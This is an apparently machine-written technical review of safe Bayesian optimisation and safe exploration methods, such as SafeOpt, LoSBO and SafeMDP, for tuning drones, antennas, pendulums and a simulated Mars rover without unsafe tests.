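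The range of gains was chosen to include values certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with one of them, because the GP's predictions were most uncertain there.

The limit was meant to exclude controllers much worse than the initial one. But the printed formula requires a cost of at most 95 per cent of the initial controller's cost, so the initial controller itself would fail. An engineer should therefore not copy the formula unchanged.

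### Separate limits for performance and safety

In these flights a single score measured both performance and safety. This worked because the score penalised speed and control effort, so unstable controllers scored badly. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) tuned a more sophisticated controller on the same drone, but scored it only on how closely the drone followed its target position. The program kept testing faster and more aggressive controllers, which scored well, until the drone had a serious crash and they ended the experiment.

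Aggressive controllers amplify measurement noise, and at some point the drone goes out of control and the score drops abruptly. A GP with a smooth kernel can't predict such a drop from good scores nearby, so the confidence band did not include it.

SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints") addresses this by modelling performance and each safety limit as separate functions. It treats a setting as safe only if the lower bound for every safety function is above its threshold. As before, the program marks the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, then tests the one with the widest band for any of the functions. The original theorem's guarantees still hold.

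The drone trials had an added limit of 0.5 radians per second on the highest angular velocity, because a drone close to instability swings back and forth. The move is difficult to make at less than about 0.4, so normal flights came close to the limit. With this limit, the search stopped before it reached the dangerous controllers. It found better controllers by increasing the damping, which allowed a somewhat faster response without the swinging.

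A safety limit can also apply to a summary of the states in a trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. This gives a search over settings some of the protection of a state limit. The engineer still has to know which quantity gives early warning of danger. Angular velocity worked because it rises gradually as the controller becomes more aggressive, whereas the position error improves right up to the crash.

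Berkenkamp and colleagues then had the drone fly circles with a radius of one metre. It had to keep its average tracking error below 0.2 metres and stay within the limit on angular velocity. They treated speed as an extra input to the GP, so that flights at one speed provided information about slightly higher speeds. Starting at 1 metre per second, the program always chose the highest speed for which it had already identified a safe controller. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, where even the best controller only just met the limit on tracking error. At higher speeds the best settings were less aggressive, so a controller tuned only for slow flight would have been the wrong choice.

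They kept the kernel settings fixed throughout, because fitting them to data that the search itself had selected can produce confidence bands that miss the true function. They recommend choosing short length scales in advance, although this requires more tests. SafeOpt-MC is practical mainly for tuning a few parameters, because both the computation and the choice of a suitable prior become difficult with many.

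### Expanding only where it helps

SafeOpt runs many tests on the edge of the safe set. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduces StageOpt, which uses a fixed number of tests only to enlarge the safe set and then uses the rest to look for the best setting inside it. The second stage can use any standard optimiser, which makes the method easy to adapt, for example to a user who can compare two settings but cannot score them. The engineer has to decide in advance when to switch. If the first stage is too short, the best setting may not yet be certified as safe, and if it is too long, it wastes tests on parts of the edge that do not matter.

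*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this waste with a method called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). An ordinary optimiser with no safety rule of its own suggests settings to test. If a suggested setting is already certified as safe, GoOSE tests it immediately. If the setting is not certified but might still prove safe, GoOSE runs tests inside the safe set that could help to certify it. These tests continue until the setting is certified or GoOSE establishes that it cannot be certified to the required accuracy. In the second case, GoOSE removes the setting from the options and the optimiser suggests another.

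In the table's example, GoOSE would test setting 1.0 immediately if the optimiser suggested it, whereas SafeOpt tests 1.9 first. If the optimiser suggested 2.4, GoOSE would also test 1.9 first, because a good score there could certify 2.4 as safe.

GoOSE has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt. In the worst case it still explores everything within reach, but it usually needs to explore less. Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 with one input and 10 with two. The average gap between the tested settings and the best reachable one shrank fastest with GoOSE. The advantage was larger with two inputs, where the safe region has a boundary to explore instead of a few end points.

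These tests favoured GoOSE in one respect, because the function to maximise was also the safety function. The highest score was therefore as far above the safety threshold as possible, and knowing exactly where the safe region ended was of little use. But the drone's best controller at 1.8 metres per second was right at its limit. For a problem like that, any method has to explore the relevant part of the safe region's edge, so GoOSE's saving would probably be smaller.

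### Reaching a separate safe region

StageOpt and GoOSE still can't cross an unsafe gap between safe regions, so they may miss the best settings if those lie outside the region where the search starts. Separate safe regions can occur even in simple linear systems, and walking robots can have several different gaits that each work well. *GoSafe* (2021) addresses this problem for robots and other systems that move.

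SafeOpt assumes that every trial runs to the end. But a robot about to fall often has time to switch to another controller. GoSafe learns from experience a set of states from which a backup controller can recover safely. It can then try an uncertified controller and switch to the backup if failure is close. If the trial succeeds, GoSafe can start searching another safe region from the new controller.

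GoSafe therefore adds a limit on states back into a search over settings. While it tries an uncertified controller, safety depends on whether the backup can take over in time. This suits a robot whose sensors measure its state many times a second, but it would not suit choosing spinal stimulation settings, because a painful pulse would hurt the patient before anyone could react.

### Current use

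Most studies that tune real machines by Bayesian optimisation don't use these safeguards. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware published up to 2025. Of these, 57 used the method without extensions, and only 16 used safe exploration. Another 10 included limits that were unknown in advance but allowed the search to break them, as long as the final setting met them.

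Studies have applied safe exploration to quadrotors, a legged robot, an autonomous race car, a free-electron laser and high-precision positioning systems for the semiconductor industry. In most practical applications, engineers set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3, and many keep the kernel settings fixed, as in the drone flights. The race-car study nevertheless reported safety violations and attributed them to wrong kernel settings. Stenger and colleagues also found that the great majority of hardware studies tune fewer than ten parameters, and that methods in the literature are more advanced than those engineers use outside laboratory demonstrations.

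A newer idea is to share data between similar systems. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applies it to mobile-phone antennas. An engineer can adjust an antenna's tilt and beam width, but may need a day to measure the effect of each change, and a bad setting can leave users without coverage. The paper's method, CoSBO, assumes the network operator already has data on how beam width affects each antenna. It finds the antenna whose response is most similar to the new one's, takes ten data points on tilt from it, and adds them to the new antenna's GP. SafeOpt-MC then runs as usual.

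On 15 simulated networks, with ten starting points in each, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week in a real network. For beam width, the two methods performed similarly, though CoSBO did slightly better early on. When the data came from the least similar antenna instead, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

Borrowed data also lets CoSBO identify safe settings far from any tested on the new antenna. In one example, the ten points produced three separate safe regions, and CoSBO explored all of them. It can therefore reach safe regions separated by unsafe settings without a backup controller, but only if the other antenna is similar. CoSBO gives borrowed data less weight by treating the correlation between the two antennas as an extra input to the GP, with a value of 1 for the new antenna's own data.

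This may not be enough protection. If that input has a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, the value the paper lists for its models, the model still treats data from an antenna with a correlation of only 0.15 as 70 per cent correlated with the new antenna's own. The main comparison measured how quickly each method found good settings, not how often an antenna broke its coverage limit. Castell Blasco and Bouton also scaled the functions using their true minimum and maximum, which an operator would have to estimate. They suggest requiring a minimum correlation before CoSBO uses another antenna's data, but leave this to future work.

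## Ten thousand simulated runs: how often safe Bayesian optimisation breaks its limits

Engineers who run safe Bayesian optimisation on real machines usually set the confidence band's multiplier β to 2 or 3. SafeOpt's safety theorem requires the band to contain the true function at every setting and after every test, which these values don't guarantee. A formula gives a large enough β, but it needs a bound on the function's RKHS norm, which engineers rarely know. Fiedler and colleagues therefore built random functions with a known norm and ran SafeOpt on them thousands of times to count how often it tested an unsafe setting.

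### The β that a guarantee needs

The formula is

β = B + (R/σ) √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

If the function's RKHS norm is at most B, a band with this β contains the function everywhere and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, and σ² is the noise variance assumed in the GP. R measures the size of the real noise and equals its standard deviation when the noise is normal.

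Each part accounts for a different source of error. B covers how the function may vary between measurements, which would be uncertain even without noise. The ratio R/σ corrects for setting the GP's noise level too low. The determinant grows with the number of tests, because each new measurement adds noise that can pull the predicted mean away from the truth. The last term grows as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks.

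Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the GP assumes that value, and δ is 1 per cent. The formula then gives these values of β:

| Data | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Ten tests at the same setting | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Ten tests far apart | 8.4 | 17.4 |

Repeated tests at one setting add little to β because their noise largely averages out. Lowering δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent also has little effect, raising the last figure in the table from 17.4 to 18.0. The norm has a larger effect because it adds directly to β. All of these values are well above 2 or 3.

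The formula follows from a doctoral thesis published in 2012, but few machine-learning researchers have used it. The better-known versions contain large constants or replace the determinant with a quantity that is difficult to compute. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that this may be why programmers chose a constant instead of using a formula. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt did this, so the safety theorem does not apply to those implementations.

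### How often a band with β = 2 misses the function

To test the constant, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 on the range from −2 to 2. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each one. They checked whether the whole function lay inside the band with β = 2. Across the 100 functions, the function left the band in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

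This large spread means that the result depended mainly on the function rather than on the noise. If every function had the same 27 per cent chance of leaving the band, the counts would have a standard deviation of only about 45. If 27 per cent of the functions always left it and the rest never did, the standard deviation would be about 4,450. The reported figure is close to the second value, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for many others.

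The position of the measurements may explain this. According to the paper, they all lay between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole range. If the prior variance is 1, a band with β = 2 runs from −2 to 2 far from any measurement. A norm of 10 allows values of up to 10, and a function that rises above 2 in that region leaves the band in every data set.

An engineer tunes one particular machine, so the average failure rate can overstate or understate the risk. Even if β = 2 has worked on several machines, it may fail almost every time on the next.

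### From a wrong band to an unsafe test

A wrong band leads to an unsafe test only if the function falls below the band where SafeOpt relies on the lower bound. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself, with a safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the function's steepest slope.

On one function, SafeOpt with β = 2 tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With β set by the formula, using the function's true norm of 10 and a δ of 1 per cent, no run tested an unsafe setting. When the formula used a norm of 2.5, which is too low, 1,338 runs did.

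This function appears to be the worst of 100, because the same percentages appear as the worst case in the results for the whole set:

| SafeOpt's multiplier | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm of 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
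| Formula, norm of 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the true score of the setting the search recommends, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0 per cent and the function's maximum is 100 per cent.

The average failure rate with β = 2 is therefore about 4 per cent, much lower than the 29 per cent on the worst function but still four times the 1 per cent allowed in the formula. With a norm of 2.5, the average is 0.86 per cent, but the rate on one function was 13 per cent. The 1 per cent limit in SafeOpt's theorem applies to each function, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the problem.

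SafeOpt's bands can also only shrink, so once a band has excluded the true value at some setting, later measurements cannot correct the band.

With the true norm, none of a million runs included an unsafe test, although the theorem allows up to 10,000 unsafe runs. The formula is more conservative than necessary on functions like these, so the search often failed to start.

Constant values of β have worked better on real machines, including the quadrotor that SafeOpt first tuned, than in these simulations. Fiedler and colleagues do not dispute these successes, but conclude that SafeOpt as engineers use it is a cautious method without a safety guarantee. Trial and error could find a good β for a particular machine, but if no failure is acceptable, the trials would need the protection that β is supposed to provide.

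### Why a very large norm is no remedy

Runs are less likely to start if an engineer who does not know the norm assumes a very large one for safety. In the tests, doubling the assumed norm from 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30 to 68 per cent, because a larger norm widens the confidence band and the algorithm can then certify fewer settings as safe.

Repeating tests narrows the band slowly. Suppose the noise and δ are the same as in the earlier example, and a search can certify a neighbour only if the lower bound at one setting is within 0.3 of the predicted score.

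| Multiplier | Distance of the lower bound after one test | Tests needed to reach 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Formula, B = 10 | 1.4 | 23 |
| Formula, B = 20 | 2.4 | 66 |
| Formula, B = 100 | 10.3 | about 1,200 |

A tenfold safety factor on the norm therefore turns 23 tests into about 1,200, and that is only for the first step.

It is also unclear what counts as a large norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit on it. Some explain what the norm penalises, such as rapid oscillation. Others can be computed from function values, but they generally give only lower limits, and they use exact values, while experiments give noisy ones.

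No finite bound B is correct if the true function lies outside the kernel's RKHS, which can happen when a squared-exponential kernel has too long a length scale.

### The wrong length scale

Fiedler and colleagues tested such a mistake with Matérn kernels by giving the GP a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe tests in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function's failure rate cannot be lower than the average. Either figure is about ten times the permitted rate, even though the search used the formula for β.

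A length scale five times too short reduced performance, but choosing the wrong kernel family made almost no difference. With the right length scale, a squared-exponential GP did about as well as a Matérn GP on functions from a Matérn-3/2 kernel. The length scale may therefore deserve more attention than the kernel family.

Safety violations also occurred outside simulations, on the autonomous race car, and its operators blamed wrong kernel settings. Stenger and colleagues list that study among those that used a β of 2 and a Matérn-3/2 kernel with short length scales, which is usually the cautious choice of kernel. Because β was so small, it is hard to know whether better kernel settings alone would have prevented the violations.

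### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the GP from the safety decision. Their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L for the function and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a test at x_t gives the score y_t, a new setting x joins the safe set if

y_t − E − L d(x_t, x) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two lines:

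f(x_t) ≥ y_t − E, because the noise is at most E

f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L d(x_t, x) ≥ y_t − E − L d(x_t, x) ≥ h

If the starting settings are safe and L and E are correct, every later test is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. For example, with a threshold of 0, a score of 0.5, L = 1 and E = 0.02, every setting within a distance of 0.48 is safe.

LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe setting to test next. A wrong length scale or a small β can make that choice inefficient but not unsafe, so the engineer can adjust both during the search. With β = 2, LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the comparison, and only 0.018 per cent of its runs never started. Its final performance was 90.9 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for SafeOpt with the true norm.

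There is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything within reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on the GP's band to determine which settings are safe, so it doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they saw no such case.

LoSBO's safety rule can cause its search to get stuck. The noise in the tests was at most 0.01, but Fiedler and colleagues set the noise limit E to 0.02, because a safe setting just above the threshold can produce a score below it and set off a false alarm. With E at 0.02, a setting whose true score is within 0.01 of the threshold can never certify another setting as safe, however often the search repeats the test. LoSBO uses repeated measurements one at a time, whereas SafeOpt can average them.

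The noise limit is a strong assumption for some sensors, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If E is three standard deviations, a single score has a 0.13 per cent chance of being too high by more than E, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 tests is 2.7 per cent. Not every such error would lead to an unsafe test, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

A Lipschitz constant requires less knowledge than a norm bound. For a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale ℓ, a function with a norm of at most B never has a slope above B/ℓ, so a norm bound also gives a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant does not give a norm bound, because a function with a sharp corner can have a modest slope but no finite norm. A slope limit can come from physics or, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest, from a detailed simulation. Estimating it from tests on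 the machine is not a safe alternative, because those tests would also have to be safe.

In the simulations, the Lipschitz constant L came from the true function, which an engineer does not have. The function's slope can also be extreme where safety matters most. Suppose a machine multiplies its distance from the target by a fixed factor at every step, starting from 1. After 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 has reduced the distance to 0.00005, while a factor of 1.0001 has increased it to about 22,000. An L large enough to cover this jump would make every step in the search tiny.

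Fiedler and colleagues also developed a variant for problems with more parameters and ran it on functions with up to ten inputs. SafeOpt needs a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around the tested settings, so a standard optimiser can search inside each ball without a grid. According to Stenger and colleagues, engineers have used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller.

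### Estimating the norm from the data

Another response is to keep SafeOpt's band but estimate B during the search. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* by generating 1,000 random functions after each test. Each is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps that fits the measurements so far to within the noise. The program sorts the functions by norm and uses one of the larger norms as B. With their settings, it may skip nearly 80 norms larger than the one it uses. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise B but not lower it.

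The resulting B is at least the true norm with 90 per cent probability. This holds with 99 per cent confidence, which allows for an unlucky set of random functions. When δ is 1 per cent, the probability that the whole search is safe is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent. This is a much weaker guarantee than the 99 per cent SafeOpt gives when the norm is known.

The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this, because the machine's function is fixed and nobody knows what distribution produced it. They argue that guessing a norm in advance also restricts the possible functions, and that their method at least adjusts its estimate as data arrive. Their first version, described in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average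 norm of the random functions was at least as large as the true one.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the newer method underestimated the norm only twice. But the method needs a limit on the size of its random bumps, and choosing this limit partly replaces guessing the norm. With 500 bumps whose heights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a typical random function has a norm of about 13 before the program fits it to any data. This is higher than the norm of any test function, so the early estimates were likely to be high enough. For a machine whose function had a norm of 50, the same settings could give a dangerously low estimate until there were enough measurements to show how rough the function was.

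The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A controller's score may vary gently among safe settings but fall steeply where the machine becomes unstable, so a single norm for the whole range would make the search too cautious where the score varies gently.

Tokmak and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, including landing a spacecraft in wind. Their method improved every controller without an unsafe test. SafeOpt often broke the limit when the assumed norm was small, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the norm was large. On a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, all 30 tests of two controller gains were safe, and the controller improved considerably.

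### Noise with occasional large errors

The formula for β also assumes that very large measurement errors are extremely rare and that the noise level is the same at every setting. Radar and network delays can violate the first assumption, and tests of an aggressive controller may be noisier than tests of a gentle one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the formula's noise term with one based on simulated noise.

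For each test, their program draws many noise values from a model of the sensor and takes the largest as a limit on the real error. With their settings and a single function to learn, it needs 71 draws for the first test and 128 for the twentieth. The noise part of β grows with the combined size of these limits. The engineer has to supply a realistic noise model. The method also does not solve the problem of the unknown norm, because B must still be at least the true norm.

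In one simulated example, where the noise had occasional large values and grew with the setting, the usual formula led to unsafe tests and the new band did not. But the usual formula was used with an R of 0.00001, although the scale of the real noise was a fifth of the setting's value. Its failure may therefore be due more to a badly wrong noise level than to rare large errors. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned a simulated robot arm over 200 tests without breaking its limit, but there they assumed normally distributed noise.

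### Treating the function as a random draw

A band does not need an RKHS norm if the unknown function is a random draw from a known distribution. Lederer and colleagues assume it is drawn from a GP prior. β can then be much smaller. If a search covers 1,000 settings over 20 rounds with a total risk of 1 per cent, dividing the risk equally among the 20,000 predictions gives a β of about 5, compared with 13.7 after a single test in the earlier example with a norm of 10.

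A 99 per cent guarantee for a function drawn at random from the prior is an average over all the functions that the prior might produce, so a method could satisfy it and still always fail on 1 per cent of them. Fiedler and colleagues therefore consider such bounds unsuitable for SafeOpt, which is meant to be safe on whichever function it is applied to. An engineer who does not know which function the machine has may reasonably care about the average, but it is the right probability only if the prior describes such machines correctly, including the length scale.

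*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) introduced bands that also treat the function as a random draw, but not necessarily from a GP. The engineer chooses a set of basic shapes and a distribution for their weights. A program then generates many functions that fit the data, and the band at each setting runs from the lowest of them to the highest. The shapes can include sudden jumps, which suits a controller that abruptly becomes unstable.

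The number of functions that the program needs depends on how that number is calculated. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory requires 21,338 functions to produce a band that contains the true function with 90 per cent probability (at 99.9 per cent confidence). Only 41 of those functions touched the edge of the band, and the others did not affect it.

A newer theory uses this by allowing the influential functions to be counted afterwards, and 674 functions were then enough. Of these, 28 shaped the band. If the true function comes from the same source as the 674, it should fall outside the band about as often as one of them would fall outside a band formed from the others, which is roughly 28 times in 674, or 4 per cent. The theorem adds a margin to this figure in case the sample is unrepresentative.

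Tokmak and colleagues used these bands to tune two gains on a real pendulum like the one in the norm-estimation study. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. In 20 tests the controller improved and never broke either limit. The theorem guarantees less, because its 90 per cent probability applies to each test separately. It would allow an average of two unsafe tests in 20, even if the true function came from the chosen distribution.

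## A simulated Mars rover: entering only states from which it can return

An engineer tuning a controller can switch from one certified setting to any other. But a robot exploring a physical area has to cross the places in between, so those must be safe too. It may also reach a place that is safe in itself but has no safe way out.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration methods don't account for this danger, because they assume that the robot can get from any state to any other and so no mistake is permanent. They contrast this with skiers, who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back up. Their method is limited to plans that keep a way back open. Enforcing this rule exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large problem, so they use an approximation that is safe but may explore less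 than it could.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the idea with SafeOpt. Their method, SafeMDP, needs less computation because it checks separately whether a place is safe and whether the robot can enter and leave it.

### Three tests for every new place

SafeMDP divides the area into a finite number of cells and assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads. It does not know a safety quantity r, which must be at least h in every cell it enters. A GP predicts r in unvisited cells from noisy measurements. SafeMDP admits a new cell only if it passes three tests:

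1. Safety: the confidence band, extended with a Lipschitz constant as in SafeOpt, shows that r is at least h.
2. Reachability: one action leads there from a cell that SafeMDP has already admitted.
3. Return: some route leads from the cell back to the admitted ones, and every cell on the route passes the safety test.

To apply the return test, the program works backwards. It starts with the admitted cells, adds every safe cell from which one action leads into that set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. A return route can have many steps and may cross cells the robot has never visited, so the test relies on the GP's predictions there.

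As in SafeOpt, the robot next measures at the most uncertain cell that might enlarge the safe set. It drives there by the shortest safe route, which can be long.

SafeMDP's theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt's and also requires safe routes between all the starting cells. A single starting cell meets this requirement if the robot can stay there. Under these assumptions, the robot stays safe with at least a chosen probability and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy.

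### A cell with no way back

In this example, a rover can drive down any slope but cannot safely climb more than 0.47 m in one step. Safety then depends on the step rather than the cell, which SafeMDP handles by treating each step as an extra state. Four cells, A, B, C and D, form a square in clockwise order. The rover has explored A and D, which are almost level with each other. With β = 2, the GP predicts the following:

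| Step | Predicted climb (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Upper bound (m) | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −0.60 | 0.05 | −0.50 | Yes |
| B to A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 | No |
| B to C | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | Yes |
| C to D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | No |

The rover can safely step down from A into B. But the only certified move from B leads to C, and the climb from C to D might be too steep. B therefore passes the safety test but fails the return test. Without the return test, the rover could drive into B and then be able to move only between B and C.

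If more measurements from A and D reduce the standard deviation of the last step to 0.03 m, with the same predicted climb, the upper bound on that climb falls to 0.46 m. SafeMDP can then certify the route from B through C to D, and it admits both cells.

### Results on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, using a height map of a real area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can travel 20 metres before it can receive new instructions and can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the safety limit at 25 degrees, which is 11 cm less climb per metre than the rover can manage. They divided the area into one-metre cells, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre cells.

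The GP modelled the height of the ground, with a length scale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres. Before any measurement, the height difference between neighbouring cells therefore has a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. This is almost twice the permitted climb, so the rover can certify a step only after measuring nearby.

The rover started on fairly flat ground, near a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Turchetta and colleagues ran each method for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

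| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| Without the return test | Soon got stuck, with no safe route to its next target |
| Without the safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe step |
| Random steps | Attempted an unsafe step after some exploration |
| Both tests, but no preference for cells that might enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

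The method without the safety test still checked for a way back, but this did not help because its model of movement treated Mars as flat, so every cell appeared to have a return route. The return test is therefore only as reliable as the safety predictions along the route.

The comparison used one map and one starting point, and the theorem did not cover the settings it used. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which makes the multiplier, the square root of β, about 1.4. With their noise and prior for the heights, and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem would require a multiplier of at least 380 after a single measurement. They also had to tune the kernel settings to make exploration both safe and useful, which a rover on unknown ground could not do by trial and error.

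### Recovery regions for continuous motion

A pendulum swings continuously instead of moving from cell to cell, and it cannot stop at an arbitrary point. For such systems, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) use a different return condition in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*. They fix a controller and look for the states from which it will bring the system back to rest, which form the controller's region of attraction.

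The method uses a Lyapunov function V to find states from which the system will come to rest. Like energy, V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V is always falling in the region where it is at most some level c, except at the resting point, a system that starts in this region can never leave it and must end up at rest.

The rate at which V changes depends on how the system moves, which the engineer knows only in part. Let f be the motion that the known model predicts under the controller, and let a GP with mean μ and standard deviation s describe the model's error. For a system with one state variable x, the test is

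V′(x) [f(x) + μ(x)] + β |V′(x)| s(x) < −Lτ

where V′ is the slope of V. The left side is the highest rate of change that the confidence band allows, so V must fall even under the worst dynamics in the band. A program can check only a grid of points with spacing τ. The margin Lτ covers the states in between, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the rate. The program then finds the largest c for which every grid point in the region passes.

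The test as printed includes the resting point, where the rate is zero, so the test can never pass there. A working program has to skip a small region around that point, a region the method already assumes to be safe.

Suppose f(x) = −x, V(x) = x², β is 2 and the GP predicts an average error of zero. The GP's standard deviation is 0.1 at x = 0.5, 0.4 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 1.5. A measurement at x = 1 reduces these values to 0.08, 0.05 and 0.6.

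| State x | Predicted rate of V | Worst rate before | Worst rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | +2.70 | −0.90 |

Before the measurement, the recovery region cannot include x = 1.5, because V might rise there. Afterwards it can, if the states in between also pass the test. The measurement was inside the old region, so the region grew without a risky experiment. The standard deviation at x = 1.5 is still higher than it was at x = 1 before the measurement, but x = 1.5 passes because the controller pulls back more strongly farther out. A fixed ceiling on the variance would not account for that difference.

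Berkenkamp and colleagues always measure at the most uncertain state in the current region. They assume another controller can take the system there without leaving the region, for example by switching to the original controller at the boundary. Unlike SafeMDP, their method does not plan the route, and they note that in practice the choice of state must also depend on which states the system can safely reach.

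They tested the method on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, with a motor too weak to recover it from more than 30 degrees. The known model was linear, ignored friction and used a mass of 0.1 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. If the motor can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees, the limit under this model would be about 43 degrees. The recovery region computed from the model alone therefore included states from which the real pendulum would fall.

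The learning method started with angles of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimated region lay inside the true one. The estimate was smaller than necessary, partly because of the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce but with more computation. Berkenkamp and colleagues again used a multiplier of 2. They describe the work as a theoretical foundation.

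This method keeps the controller and the Lyapunov function fixed, so better data cannot improve either. Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, recompute both each time they update the GP with new data. With their polynomial kernel, the GP's mean and variance are polynomials. A program can then prove that V falls throughout a region, without using a grid, by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Their method assumes that a polynomial can closely approximate the unknown dynamics near the resting point.

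The polynomial kernel also avoids a weakness of the squared-exponential kernel, whose standard deviation levels off far from the data. The polynomial kernel's prior standard deviation is zero at the resting point and keeps growing with distance from it. While exploring, the system moves towards states with higher variance but stays inside the current recovery region.

### Where exploration has to stop

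A more accurate model lets the agent certify a larger region, and data from that region further improve the model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses where this cycle ends. Instead of a GP, the paper uses a model that lists every possible next state for each state and action, and it assumes that the true next state is always on the list. A GP's confidence band could supply such a list, but it would contain the true next state only with high probability.

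Yang and colleagues define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs that meet the safety limit. Every next state on a pair's list must also have at least one action in the zone, so the system can stay safe forever. This requirement is weaker than SafeMDP's return test, because a crater with a flat floor would count as feasible if a rover could drive around in it safely, even if it could never get out. Yang and colleagues can accept this because they assume that each experiment may start from any chosen state.

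Exploration alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone to delete next states that the data rule out. For state-action pairs outside the zone, the only evidence comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much their next states can differ from those measured nearby. Yang and colleagues prove that the largest zone can grow only if the new data rule out at least one possible next state for a pair outside it.

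Exploration must stop at a point called the equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as accurate as data from the zone allow. The search has reached this point if a round changes neither the zone nor the model. With finitely many states and actions, this always happens within a finite number of rounds. Safe states may remain outside the zone, but no safe experiment can confirm that they are safe without a stronger assumption about the dynamics.

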